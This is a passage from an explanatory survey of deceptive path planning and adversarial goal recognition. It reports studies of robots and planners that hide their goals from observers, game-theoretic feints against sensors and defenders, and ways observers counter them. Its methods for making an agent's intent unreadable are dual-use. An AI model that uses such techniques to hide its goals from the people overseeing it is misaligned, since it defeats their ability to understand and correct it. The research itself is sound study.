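They compared the two planners in a study of 320 people, along with Masters and Sardina's "false goal first" strategy and the ordinary shortest path. The map was a small grid with obstacles and two possible goals. Each person saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path, then guessed the goal and said how confident they were. People guessed wrongly ten times as often with the new planner as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with Dragan's. Going to the false goal first also worked well. That strategy and the new planner both misled people up to the halfway point,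 while Dragan's path revealed the real goal soon after the first quarter.

In a second study, 240 people saw a map with four possible goals. "False goal first" deceived people poorly. It went first to the false goal nearest the real one, and that goal lay on a shortest route to the real goal, so the path was the same as a non-deceptive one. The new planner was significantly more deceptive than "false goal first", but not significantly better than Dragan's at producing wrong guesses or misplaced confidence. However, when people also named the second most likely goal, they were significantly more likely to get both guesses wrong with the new planner than with Dragan's.

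These studies show that planning with a model of the observer can mislead real people, at least when they see a path once and have no reason to be careful. The studies don't show that the new planner beats the best of Masters and Sardina's strategies, because they compared it with the simple one that visits a false goal, not the more efficient one that avoids truthful steps.

The planner can also keep to a deadline. Savas and colleagues used real traffic speeds from Manhattan to plan a drive with an 80% chance of arriving on time. With a 40-minute deadline, the car first drove towards a false destination. With 30 minutes, there was no time for this, so the car took the shortest route.

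### Does a warning help?

A natural remedy is to tell observers that the agents might be deceiving them. Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) tried this with 320 people in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*. Participants watched a team of agents and guessed which two of three locations the team would end up divided between. The researchers told half of the participants about the deception and kept it from the others until the end.

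The score combined accuracy with confidence, so a confident wrong answer counted against a participant. Both deceptive strategies lowered scores compared with honest movement, and exaggeration lowered them more than ambiguity did. The researchers expected the warning to raise scores when the movement was deceptive, but it made no consistent difference.

People also scored better when an honest team was heading for locations near the start than when it was heading for more distant ones. The pattern was the same in a mirror-image version of the experiment with 315 people, so it didn't depend on which side of the screen the goals were on. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards nearby goals. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve bias, which is that the honest paths to the more distant locations happened to pass close to a last deceptive point, so even an ideal observer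 would have found them harder to read.

Suspecting deception can also make observers less accurate. In the experiments in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), people were less accurate overall than a naive recogniser, even when the actor was honest. Honest paths misled them early on, presumably because they suspected that the actor was feigning. Deceptive paths still misled them three quarters of the way along. If this explanation is right, expecting deception without knowing which kind can make people worse at judging honest actors without helping them much against dishonest ones.

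Many people don't suspect deception, even after it has happened. When Dragan and colleagues used a real robot arm that swung towards one bottle before taking the other, observers found innocent explanations for the detour, such as that the arm was finding the right angle for its grip. In a follow-up, 12 people played a game in which they tried to guess which bottle the robot was going for and take it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. Seven thought it had done so on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer was responsible, and three thought the arm had to move that way. Few people know how a robot arm ought to move, so they can excuse a detour that they wouldn't excuse in a person reaching for a bottle.

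After the robot deceived them, players trusted it less and rated it a better opponent. These changes were measured in only 12 people, so they are a rough guide at best. Exaggeration also stopped being the most effective strategy once the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly.

### Deception in plans that aren't paths

Most of this work concerns movement, but a firm's deliveries or a sequence of computer commands can also mislead an observer. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) adapts deceptive planning to any problem that an ordinary planner can solve.

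Price and colleagues also changed the definition of deception. They call an action truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan for the real goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. This definition doesn't depend on any particular recogniser, but it treats ambiguity differently from Masters and Sardina's. Suppose the shortest routes to two exits of a park begin with the same stretch of path, and the observer thinks both exits equally likely. Walking along that stretch is deceptive by Masters and Sardina's definition, because the observer doesn't think the real exit more likely than the other. Price and colleagues call it truthful, arguing that an observer who still considers the real goal possible has not been fooled.

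Their score for a plan is the proportion of its actions that are deceptive, divided by the proportion of its cost that is extra. In one example, a robot must collect coloured keys to reach its goal, and the best plan costs 24. If the robot first completes the false goal that needs the most similar keys, the plan costs 48 and has 14 deceptive actions, for a score of (14/48) / (24/48), or about 0.58. If it collects only the keys that the two goals share before going on to the real goal, the plan costs 30 and has four deceptive actions, for a score of about 0.67. The second plan scores higher because it has more deceptive actions per unit of extra cost, although it has far fewer in total.

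The keys are landmarks, since no plan can succeed without them. Four of the twelve methods that Price and colleagues tested use landmarks in this way. The other eight send the actor through an intermediate state chosen for its distance from the possible goals. One picks a "halfway state" between the real goal and the goal closest to the start, minimizing the distance from that state to the farther of the two goals.

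The methods were tested on ten problems in each of three settings, which were a grid with keys and locks, a set of lettered blocks to arrange into words, and a delivery network with trucks and planes. Every problem had three possible goals. The table gives the average plan cost and the proportion of the plan during which a landmark-based recogniser failed to rank the real goal first.

| Method | Grid: cost | Grid: errors | Blocks: cost | Blocks: errors | Deliveries: cost | Deliveries: errors |
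|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 6.8 | 31% | 8.0 | 33% | 13.7 | 40% |
| Halfway state | 8.2 | 75% | 12.0 | 41% | 16.0 | 54% |
| False goal first | 14.0 | 83% | 17.7 | 79% | 21.3 | 91% |
| Goal with most similar landmarks first | 15.6 | 85% | 21.9 | 79% | 22.3 | 91% |

Completing a false goal first worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and choosing that goal by its landmarks made little difference to the recogniser's errors. In the delivery problems, completing a false goal first roughly doubled those errors and raised plan cost by 55%. Higher-cost plans were generally more deceptive in all three settings. Price and colleagues recommend the intermediate states for large problems, where completing an unnecessary goal could add too much to the plan cost, but these states take much longer to find. In the delivery problems, the halfway state took 66 seconds to plan, compared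 with about 3 seconds for going to the nearest false goal first.

The score doesn't always match the recogniser's errors. On the grid, the halfway state scores only 0.1, against 0.5 for completing a false goal first. Yet it raised the recogniser's error rate from 31% to 75% while adding only about a fifth to the cost, which looks like the best trade-off in the table. The score doesn't count ambiguity, which is most of what a halfway state provides. The score might be the better measure for an actor who needs the observer to commit to the wrong goal, but the error rate is more useful for one who only needs to delay recognition.

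Price and colleagues also ran a simpler recogniser that doesn't use landmarks. With honest plans on the grid, it failed to rank the real goal first in 72% of cases, so adding landmarks cut its errors by more than half. When the actor completed a false goal first, landmarks reduced the errors only from 92% to 83%. When the actor was deceptive in the delivery problems, landmarks made no real difference, with errors of 90% without them and 91% with them. Both recognisers assume the actor is pursuing its goal efficiently, and interpreting the plan better doesn't help much when that assumption is false.

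## Recognition as a game between opponents

A deceiver that always misleads in the same way reveals its goal to anyone who knows the habit. Suppose a footballer taking penalties always glances at one corner and shoots at the other. The first goalkeeper he faces may dive the wrong way, but one who has studied him will dive to the corner he didn't glance at. If he switches to glancing at the corner he means to hit, goalkeepers will eventually notice that too. Masters and Sardina avoid this problem in their planners by assuming that the observer never suspects deception. Without that assumption, game theory can be used to work out what each side should do when both know what the other is trying to achieve.

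### Why a rational deceiver randomises

The misleader in the two-goal example, who steps the wrong way four times out of five, has the same weakness as the footballer. An observer who knows this rate can guess the goal correctly 80% of the time. The misleader would do better to choose its step by tossing a coin, whatever its goal. The observer's probability for each goal then stays at 0.5, even if the observer knows about the coin.

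If the observer also guesses at random, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The actor can't gain because the guesses don't depend on its steps, and the observer can't gain because no way of guessing would be right more than half the time.

Deception cannot leave a rational observer worse off than if it had never watched, because the observer can always ignore the steps and guess from the priors. If A has a prior of 0.7, always guessing A is right 70% of the time. A naive observer can end up worse off by watching. With equal priors, it would be right about the misleader's goal only 20% of the time.

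In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) reaches a similar conclusion about lies that carry no direct penalty. He begins with the Allies' feint at Calais before they landed in Normandy on D-Day. In some of the main cases he studies, rational players exploit less rational ones but aren't fooled themselves. *Application and Value of Deception* argues that deception can nevertheless arise between strictly rational players. An opponent that ignored every signal would also lose any genuine information in them.

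Hendricks and McAfee, in *Feints*, consider an attacker who divides a budget between the real attack and misdirection. If the defender's information about the preparations is poor, the attacker always spends more on the attack than on misdirection. If the information is good, the attacker doesn't always feint, but when it does, it spends more than half of the budget on the feint. Such a large feint seems reasonable, since a well-informed defender would not mistake a small diversion for the main force.

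### Why complete concealment is rare

Tossing a coin puts the footballer at no disadvantage, but most actors make their goal harder to reach by concealing it. A walker who wants to keep two exits equally likely may have to take a longer route between them, and she must eventually turn towards one. Some goals also require steps that make no sense for any other goal. For example, a burglar has to break into the house he wants to rob, even if he first wanders past every house in the street.

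A player who knows more than its opponent sometimes does best by hiding nothing. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) includes an example, a repeated game with two possible states in which only one player knows the state. In each round, the informed player chooses top or bottom and the opponent chooses left or right. The informed player loses a point if the choices are top and left in state 1, or bottom and right in state 2. Every other outcome scores zero.

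The informed player benefits from knowing the state only if its choices depend on the state, and such choices reveal it. It could avoid all losses by always choosing bottom in state 1 and top in state 2, but its opponent would learn the state at once. To hide the state, it would have to choose top equally often in both states. If the states are equally likely, it would then lose an average of a quarter of a point per round.

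*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) credits Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with showing that, in some games, an informed player should release information gradually, through carefully chosen signals. Later work on such games found that the informed player never needs to randomise among more actions at a time than there are possible goals.

### A game against noisy sensors

An observer may also have to decide what to look for. Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, model an attacker on a computer network and an intrusion detection system with several settings. Geib and Goldman's earlier recogniser allowed for actions that the defender missed, but it did not model an attacker choosing actions because they are hard to detect. In Lisý's game, that choice is part of the attacker's strategy. The game works as follows:

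1. The actor chooses the next action in its plan. At the same time, the observer chooses a sensor setting. Neither sees the other's choice.
2. The sensor reports an action, which may be the wrong one. The observer knows how often each setting confuses each action with another.
3. The players repeat these steps until the actor completes a plan.
4. The actor receives the value of the plan divided by (1 + the number of its actions that the sensor reported correctly). The observer loses the same amount.

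A plan worth 90 gives the actor 90 if the sensor detects nothing, 45 after one correct detection and 30 after two. The actor wants a plan that is valuable and hard to detect. If two plans are about equally good but are easiest to detect under different sensor settings, the actor should randomise between them so that the observer can't know the right setting in advance.

Solving the game also gives the observer its prior probabilities. A rational actor never chooses a plan that has lower utility than another available plan, so the observer can rule out inferior plans before it sees anything. Lisý and colleagues illustrate this with three plans. The last column shows the observer's remaining probabilities after it excludes plan C.

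| Plan | Expected value to the actor | Probability from observations | Value × probability | Probability if the actor is strictly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

An ordinary recogniser chooses C because the observations favour it. A recogniser that multiplies each probability by the plan's value also chooses C. Lisý and colleagues argue that an actor who could get 9 has no reason to settle for 7, so the observer should exclude C. The observations then favour B over A.

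This conclusion depends on giving C a prior of exactly zero. The observations favour C over B by 5 to 3, so C becomes the best guess again if its prior is above 3/13, or about 23%, and A and B share the rest equally. Real attackers might choose C because they misjudge its value or want something the observer doesn't know about. If the observer's figures for the plans are wrong, assuming that the attacker is strictly rational can lead it to rule out the right answer, however strong the evidence.

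### Approximating the equilibrium

Most games of this kind are too large to solve exactly. With five choices for each player and ten moves, the full game tree has more than 10²⁰ positions. Lisý and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each player a separate tree that contains only what that player can know. The actor's tree then has fewer than 10⁷ positions and the observer's fewer than 10¹⁴.

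The program searches both trees with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that learns which choices are good by playing many simulated games. In each simulation, the program picks a plan for the actor and a series of settings for the observer, and generates the noisy reports that the observer would receive. It then calculates the payoff and updates its records for every choice involved. Later simulations favor choices that have done well but still try others. As the real game goes on, the observer keeps a list of the most probable positions in the actor's plan and runs more simulations from them.

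Lisý and colleagues expected the choices to settle into a Nash equilibrium, but they had no full proof. Earlier researchers had proved this for one-stage games with a similar selection rule.

The test used a simplified network attack with 12 possible actions, such as scanning for a service or sending malware by email. These actions could form more than 150,000 plans. The observer had three settings, suited to actions that produce high, medium or low network traffic. The recogniser ran 200 times on each of five plans. It ranked the real plan first in 38.6% of runs, and the real plan's median rank was fifth.

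The recogniser had 150,000 plans to choose from, but the five test plans all came from the program's own list of probable plans. In simulations run before the observer saw any action, the first plan appeared 30% of the time and the fifth just over 1%. The test therefore shows how well the recogniser identifies attackers who behave roughly as the program predicts. The observer's choice of settings also worked best against the first two plans and worst against the fifth, the plan a rational attacker was least likely to choose.

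The method held the attacker to a lower payoff than random settings or any fixed setting did. The researchers compared payoffs but did not test how highly an ordinary recogniser would have ranked the real plans.

An irrational opponent is a bigger problem for recognition than for defence. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the observer a minimum result, and the opponent's mistakes cannot make it worse. But it does not guarantee that the observer's beliefs are correct, since a careless attacker may do little damage while following a plan that the observer considers impossible. Lisý and colleagues acknowledge that real opponents are unlikely to be perfectly rational and suggest using a model of limited rationality instead.

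### Guarding one of several targets

*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which an adversary crosses a map towards one of several targets. The defender sees every move clearly but doesn't know which target the adversary is heading for. At each step, the defender chooses one target to protect, and the adversary doesn't find out which. The defender earns d points for every step the adversary takes, plus q points whenever it is protecting the real target. The adversary loses the same number of points and earns a reward for reaching the target.

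The shortest path may reveal the target early, but a long detour gives the defender more time to protect it. Lisý's actor must also weigh value against the risk of detection. But Ang's adversary can't hide any of its moves, so it can conceal its target only through moves that could suit more than one target.

A fully general strategy would need instructions for every route the adversary could have taken to its current position. To make the problem manageable, Ang and colleagues consider only defenders whose choice depends on where the adversary is now. Against such a defender, the adversary only has to find the cheapest path when each step costs:

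d + q × (probability that the defender is protecting the real target)

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 1 and q is 10. A step has a cost of 2 where the defender protects the real target 10% of the time, and 7 where it does so 60% of the time. The adversary would therefore prefer three of the lower-cost steps, with a total cost of 6, to one of the higher-cost steps. The defender has to choose its probabilities knowing that the adversary will look for the lowest-cost path.

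Ang and colleagues solve this game as a linear program whose size grows only moderately with the map. They prove that the adversary can't beat the solution by using a more complicated strategy. They leave open whether the defender could do better by remembering the adversary's route.

The defender can also put a penalty of 10 on a few connections between positions before the game starts. On one small grid, with q set to 10 and no other penalty for moving, penalising the best three connections raised the defender's expected score from 30 to 43.3. Some of this gain may come from the adversary choosing to use penalised connections, so the score doesn't show how much better the defender became at guessing the target.

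### An equilibrium between a deceiver and a suspicious defender

A defender may need very little memory. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, found an equilibrium for a similar game with two possible goals. Each time the attacker takes a step, the defender receives resources in proportion to the step's length and must commit them permanently to one goal. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal.

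The defender's equilibrium strategy uses only the attacker's latest step and the closest the attacker had previously come to the more likely goal. The defender protects that goal with a probability equal to the reduction in this closest distance divided by the length of the step. For example, if a step of length 2 brings the attacker 1 closer than its previous best, the probability is one half. If the step brings the attacker no closer than its previous best, the defender protects the other goal.

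Against this strategy, an attacker that starts at a distance of 15 from the more likely goal faces an expected 15 units of defence there on any route that avoids the other goal. Feinting neither helps nor harms this attacker, so it can take a detour that looks like a journey to the less likely goal. This makes attackers who really are going there harder to recognise.

Suppose the two goals have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, so that of 100 attackers, 60 want the more likely goal and 40 want the other. The 40 all follow the same path. Twenty of the 60 leave that path early and head straight for their goal, while the other 40 stay on it longer. The attackers still on the path are then evenly split between the two goals, so when an attacker stays on it, the defender's belief in the more likely goal falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The remaining 40 who want that goal turn off later, and the real goal becomes clear.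 The attackers have to randomise in exactly these proportions. If more of the 60 stayed on the path, the defender would still favour the more likely goal and would always protect it.

On a 10 × 10 grid with these priors, the expected defence at the real goal averaged 11.4 units, or 15 for attackers with the more likely goal and 6 for the others. From some starting positions on other maps, the attacker's best strategy was to go directly to the real goal because there was no useful way to deceive.

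Rostobaya and colleagues also tested the exaggerated and ambiguous paths that Dragan and her colleagues proposed. The equilibrium strategy outperformed both, and ambiguity outperformed exaggeration. But exaggeration misled Dragan's human observers most often, probably because someone who sees a path once and suspects nothing may commit to the false goal, whereas a defender who allows for feints will not commit so easily.

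A naive defender did almost as well as the equilibrium defender against the equilibrium attacker. On the same 10 × 10 grid, it placed an average of 11 units at the real goal, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium defender. On a larger map without obstacles, the two defenders did equally well. The equilibrium attacker assumes a capable opponent and doesn't try to exploit a naive one. An attacker that knew the defender was naive could plan a path to exploit this.

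### Measuring deception by what it gains

Many planners measure deception by the observer's beliefs, but a false belief helps the actor only if it changes what the observer does. Rostobaya and colleagues instead measure deception by the value of information, which here means how much the defender loses by not knowing the attacker's goal. If the attacker would face 20 units of defence when the defender knows the goal and 16 when it doesn't, the value of information is 4/20, or 20%. It is zero when deception can't help the attacker.

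*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure with the roles reversed. Only the defender knows which of two sites is valuable. An attacker crosses a small grid while watching where the defender places its resources. The defender wants to strengthen the valuable site, but putting everything there would reveal it to the attacker.

In their example, the attacker initially gives site X a probability of 0.2 and site Y a probability of 0.8. The defender puts its first resources at X 71% of the time if X is the valuable site, and 16% of the time if Y is. When the attacker sees resources go to X, its probability for X becomes:

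0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.53

The defender chose these rates in anticipation of a later point on one route where the attacker must turn towards X or Y. With a belief of 0.53, the attacker expects to do equally well with either turn. The defender's expected score was −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker had known the valuable site from the start, so keeping the site secret improved the defender's expected score by 19%.

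Pan and colleagues' defender uses decoys only as far as they improve its expected score. They contrast this with "deception for the sake of deception", in which a planner tries to cause confusion even when doing so makes the result worse.

Their checks also show that randomising protects each player from an opponent who works out their strategy, though it earns them no more against an opponent in equilibrium. A defender who always strengthened the valuable site would also score −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker, but if the attacker found out, it could identify the site from the first move, and the defender's score would fall to −20.6. Similarly, an attacker who always went to the site with the higher prior would do as well as the equilibrium attacker until the defender noticed and stopped spending resources on decoys.

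### An observer that can intervene

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer that can make the actor's journey harder, for example by blocking one of two passages. The observer chooses the intervention that gives the actor the highest expected travel cost, weighting the cost of reaching each goal by that goal's probability.

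Suppose the actor's real goal is on the left. Blocking the left passage would raise its travel cost to 20, while blocking the right passage would leave it at 10. If the goal were on the right, the travel cost would be 10 with the left passage blocked and 18 with the right passage blocked. The table uses these invented figures.

| Observer's probability for the left goal | Expected cost of blocking left | Expected cost of blocking right | Observer blocks | Actor's real cost |
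|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 14 | Left | 20 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 14.8 | Right | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 17.2 | Right | 10 |

Lowering the probability that the observer assigns to the real goal from 0.5 to 0.4 halves the actor's cost, because the observer then blocks the wrong passage. Lowering it further to 0.1 has no added benefit, so a planner that simply minimised this probability might take a long detour for no gain.

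Suttle and colleagues propose two measures for the actor to minimise. The first, shown in the last column, is the actor's real cost under the intervention the observer would choose. Minimising it leads to exaggeration, because the actor tries to provoke the wrong intervention. The second is the highest expected cost the observer believes it can impose, which is 15 in the first row and 14.8 in the second row. Minimising this measure leads to ambiguity, because it is lowest, at about 14.4, when the left goal has a probability of 0.44 and the observer expects the same cost from either intervention.

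On two small grids, they compared both measures with Savas and colleagues' planner and a cautious planner that plans for the worst possible intervention. Savas and colleagues' planner sometimes made detours to confuse the observer about goals that no intervention could affect. The cautious planner reached its goal safely but could not adjust how much extra distance it accepted.

The new measures helped most during what Suttle and colleagues call the "critical deception window", when the observer's belief changes quickly with the actor's position and an intervention makes a large difference to the actor's cost. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on one grid and steps 19 to 30 on the other, although the older ambiguity method did better after step 26 of the second window. Outside the window, results varied between the two grids.

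This is only partly a game between rational opponents. The observer chooses the best intervention given its beliefs, but it forms those beliefs by naively assuming that the actor is moving efficiently. Suttle and colleagues accept this because it makes the problem much easier to compute. An observer who expected feints might block the passage that the actor seemed to be avoiding.

### Opponents that meet repeatedly

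A naive observer may not stay naive. Cao and colleagues simulated an actor making 400 journeys on a map with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network first trained to recognise goals from honest, shortest paths. On each journey, it saw roughly the first half of the path and gave a probability for each goal. The researchers then retrained it on the whole path and the real goal.

Deceptive planners with a fixed strategy did well at first, because the observer had little experience of deception. Over successive journeys, it learned which early movements went with which goals. By the last journey, it identified the real goal soon after the actor set off, because a fixed deceptive path is as informative as an honest one to an observer that has seen where it leads.

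The actor could respond by changing its strategy after every journey. In the experiment, it received the observer's probabilities and adjusted its behaviour to lower the probability assigned to its real goal. This helped for a while, but by the time the actor adjusted, the observer had always learned more.

Cao and colleagues' own method adds a second adjustment after every two journeys. This adjustment changes the strategy from which the next adjustments start, so that the actor will still be deceptive after the observer has updated. The method kept the probability of the real goal lower than any other method did throughout the 400 journeys. The last deceptive point also came later in the path, but the journeys were slightly longer.

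In another test, simulated pirates chased the actor by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The pirates caught the actor more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the actor used. The capture rate rose most slowly with the new method, so anticipating the observer delayed the decline in deception but did not prevent it.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from anticipation. Cao and colleagues' mathematical argument relies on a term for how the actor's path will change what the observer learns, but the simplified update they used in the experiments appears to omit it. The new method also produced much more varied paths than the simpler one, and variety alone would make it harder for the observer to learn a pattern.

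Both sides received unusually good feedback. The observer was told the actor's true goals. A gang that watches cash vans can get similar feedback by seeing where each van ends up, but a network defender may never find out what a hacker was looking for. Without the right answers, an observer would probably learn more slowly and might even train on its own mistakes. The actor received the observer's exact probabilities after every journey, which a real opponent would be unlikely to share.

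The experiment also left out a natural comparison, an equilibrium strategy in which the actor randomises. This strategy assumes that the observer knows the actor's habits, so in theory repetition does not weaken it. Over many journeys, the observer would learn how often the actor feints, but not whether it is feinting this time. The right rates are hard to find on a large map. Rostobaya and colleagues' method handles only two goals, and the linear program that Pan and colleagues use can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

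## What the observer can do besides watching

An observer who can't tell what an actor wants can act instead of waiting for the actor's next step. A shop guard who is unsure about a customer can walk round the shelf for a better view, ask "Can I help you?", rearrange the aisles or go and stand by the door. How well each action works depends on whether the customer is ignoring the guard, wants help or is trying to steal something.

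### Choosing when to look

Most goal recognisers are designed as if watching took no time away from other work. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, consider an observer with other tasks, such as a household robot that has to clean the bathroom and fetch food but also open the right door when a person wants to leave. The robot can't finish its chores if it watches the person all the time.

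In their first simulation, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits there until the robot opens it. At each step, the robot can work and gain 10 points, check where the person is and lose 2, or open a door. Opening the right door once she has reached it gains 100 points, and any other attempt loses 100. Checking leaves the robot 12 points worse off than working. Checking early isn't worth that loss, because the person could still be heading for many doors. The best strategy is to work for a few steps, check, and go back to work if she is still walking.

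In the second simulation, the person visits four places in a room and needs help at the last one. The robot sees her only when nothing blocks its view. It works nearby until she should be almost finished, then goes to find her. The table gives average scores over 1,000 runs.

| Robot's strategy | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Only recognises and helps | 68.1 | 53.3 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
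| Does both | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Does both, with a free view of the person at all times | 223.1 | 104.6 |

A permanent free view would have added only 9% to the score in the corridor and 2% in the room, so a few well-timed looks were nearly as good as constant watching. This result depends on the person being willing to wait for help. A thief wouldn't wait, and a thief who knew the robot's routine could take the revealing steps between looks. This is why the observer in Lisý's network game randomises its sensor settings.

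### Choosing where to look

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) studies only how an observer should move to recognise a goal quickly. It begins with an observer who can place a single motion sensor. A spot on the way to only one of the two possible goals is better than a spot on the way to both, where the actor will almost certainly set the sensor off whichever goal it has. Suppose (with invented figures) that an actor passes the better spot 90% of the time if it wants goal A and 10% of the time if it wants goal B. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.9 if the sensor goes off and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the observer learns equally from either result.

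Their method applies this idea to an observer that moves around:

1. Keep a probability for every combination of the actor's goal and position.
2. Update the positions for the actor's next move, assuming that it usually takes the best step towards its goal.
3. Multiply each probability by the chance of what the observer now sees. If the actor isn't in view, every position in view drops to zero.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one, then add up the positions for each goal to get its posterior.
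5. Use Monte Carlo tree search to simulate the observer's possible moves, and choose the one that should make it most confident about the goal.

The measure of confidence is the sum of the squared goal probabilities. For two goals, the sum is 0.5 when they are equally likely, 0.82 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when the observer is certain.

The tests used small grids (10 × 10) and large ones (20 × 20), with three possible goals. The observer could cross obstacles but saw only a 5 × 5 area in front of it. The actor followed a private map of which squares were costly, so its route often looked inefficient. The table shows how often the observer gave the real goal a probability above 0.5 by the time the actor reached it. Each figure comes from 50 tasks.

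| Observer | Small grid, actor near | Small grid, actor far | Large grid, actor near | Large grid, actor far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the actor, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the actor's most probable position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Tree search | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues describe tree search as comparable to heading for the most probable position. That is fair for three of these columns, including the third, where tree search led by three tasks out of 50. On large grids with a distant actor, however, tree search succeeded half as often as heading for the most probable position. It looked only about four steps ahead on large grids, so many of its simulations probably ended before the observer found the actor.

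The clearer gain came from changing how the observer interpreted its observations. The first two observers used a version of Masters and Sardina's recogniser that ignores views in which the agent doesn't appear. Given the same observations, the recogniser that counted not seeing the agent as evidence did better in every setting.

Treating the absence of a detection as evidence is risky if the actor can anticipate the observer. Suppose an actor who wants A now avoids the sensor and passes it only 10% of the time. No detection is then equally likely under both goals, and the posterior for each should stay at 0.5. An observer who still assumes a neutral actor would give B a probability of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues assume the actor is unaware of being observed, and leave actors who respond to the observer for later work.

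### Provoking a reaction

When several plans begin in the same way, even an observer with a perfect view may not be able to tell them apart. In *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*, Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011) propose that a computer player in a strategy game should do something that an opponent would react to differently depending on its plan. Suppose an army near a gold mine is equally likely to be guarding the mine or preparing to attack, and the observer sends a scout towards the mine. If a guarding army would chase the scout 90% of the time and an attacking army 10% of the time, a chase raises the probability of guarding from 50% to 90%, and no chase does the same for attacking.

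Their program represents each plan as a set of states and the events that move the opponent from one state to the next. It finds the events that the observer could cause, predicts the opponent's possible reactions and calculates how much each event should reduce the observer's uncertainty, measured by entropy. In the example, entropy would fall from 1 to about 0.47. The program provokes the opponent only if the initial uncertainty is high enough and the expected reduction is large enough. Otherwise it waits.

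In 500 simulated scenarios, each opponent followed two of five plans that began very similarly. The average probability of identifying the right goals was 0.946 with provocation and 0.762 with an ordinary recogniser. Provocation sometimes made wrong explanations look more probable at first, but later actions tended to rule them out.

These opponents followed scripts, so they reacted to a provocation without taking its purpose into account. A human player who recognised the scout as a test could ignore it, or chase it to look like a guard. Bisson and colleagues also warn that provoking an opponent can leave the observer vulnerable. *How States Provoke Adversaries to Solicit Information* (2023) similarly argues that a state can learn how resolved an adversary is by provoking it.

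### Asking the actor

The observer can ask a cooperative actor about its goal, but it is difficult to decide when an answer is worth the interruption. Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints*, recommend asking only if the observer expects to recognise the plan too late to respond to it and no explanation is probable enough to act on.

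Fagundes and colleagues' program estimates how long recognition will take from how long it took after similar observations in the past. It estimates each plan's probability from how often that plan turned out to be the right one. If one of two remaining plans was right 20 times and the other 5 times, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the observer needs a probability of 0.9, has ten time steps left and usually takes 21 to recognise the plan, it should ask. If 0.8 were enough, it could act on the more probable plan without asking. Fagundes and colleagues checked in a simulation that the time estimates stabilised, but they did not test whether the rule leads to better-timed questions.

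A neutral actor may answer slowly or start ignoring questions that come too often. An adversary can lie, and asking it a question also reveals that the observer is unsure. Fagundes and colleagues point out that in a hostile setting, someone else could exploit the messages even if the actor is friendly.

### Redesigning the environment

An observer who controls the environment can change it beforehand to make goals easier to recognise. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure the difficulty by worst-case distinctiveness, the most steps an actor can take before its goal becomes clear. For actors who always take a shortest path, this is the longest series of steps that could begin a shortest path to either of two different goals.

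In a version of the airport example, passengers enter a hall in the middle of one wall and can step forwards, backwards, left or right. The domestic gate is four steps forward and two to the left, and the international gate is four steps forward and two to the right. A passenger can take four steps forward before a turn reveals the gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance would block the first step forward. Passengers would then have to turn left or right immediately, and anyone taking a shortest path would reveal the gate with the first step. The worst-case distinctiveness would fall to 0, and both gates would still be six steps away.

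On larger problems, Keren and colleagues find the longest shared beginning by planning for two imaginary actors at once, one for each goal. The actors get a small discount for every step they take together, so the planner separates them as late as possible. The discount must be small enough that neither actor gains by leaving its shortest path. With a discount of 0.1 per shared step, the passengers save 0.4 by walking forward together, which is less than one extra step would add. The program then looks for actions to remove from the shared part of the paths, considering only changes that don't lengthen the shortest path to any goal. In four sets of test problems, it found an improvement within half an hour in 9% to 47% of cases.

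### Actors willing to take a detour

The barrier's guarantee fails if passengers will accept a slightly longer walk. Someone going to the international gate can step left, walk forward past the barrier, return to the middle of the hall and continue forward. This route takes eight steps instead of six, and after the first six the observer still cannot tell which gate the passenger is going to.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, restore a bound by assuming a limit on the extra steps an actor will take. They prove that raising this limit can never lower the worst-case distinctiveness. For the hall described here, the figures are:

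| Extra steps allowed | Worst case without the barrier | Worst case with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

Unless there is a limit on wandering, a passenger could wander forever without revealing their gate. A limit forces them to head for it eventually, but allowing just two steps of wandering makes the barrier useless in the worst case.

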